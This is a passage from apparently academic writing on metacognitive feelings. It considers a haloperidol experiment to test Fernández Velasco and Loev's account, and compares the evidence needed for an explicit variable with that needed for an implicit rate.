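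Drug experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. Fernández Velasco and Loev suggest testing their account with haloperidol, which blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors. They predict it would weaken the connections between how well someone's memory is working, how confident she feels that she knows an answer, and whether she studies it again. But on their view dopamine helps set precision, so the drug would probably change both learning and feeling.

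Evidence for an explicit variable would be easier to find than evidence for an implicit rate. One successful intervention could reveal an explicit variable, but a failure to find one might only mean that the methods were too crude. Evidence for an implicit rate would therefore have to build up over many experiments. Researchers would need to change a participant's estimates of uncertainty, drift and noise one at a time, and find that her feeling always changed as the expected fall implies. They would also need to find that every attempt to change the feeling without changing those estimates failed.
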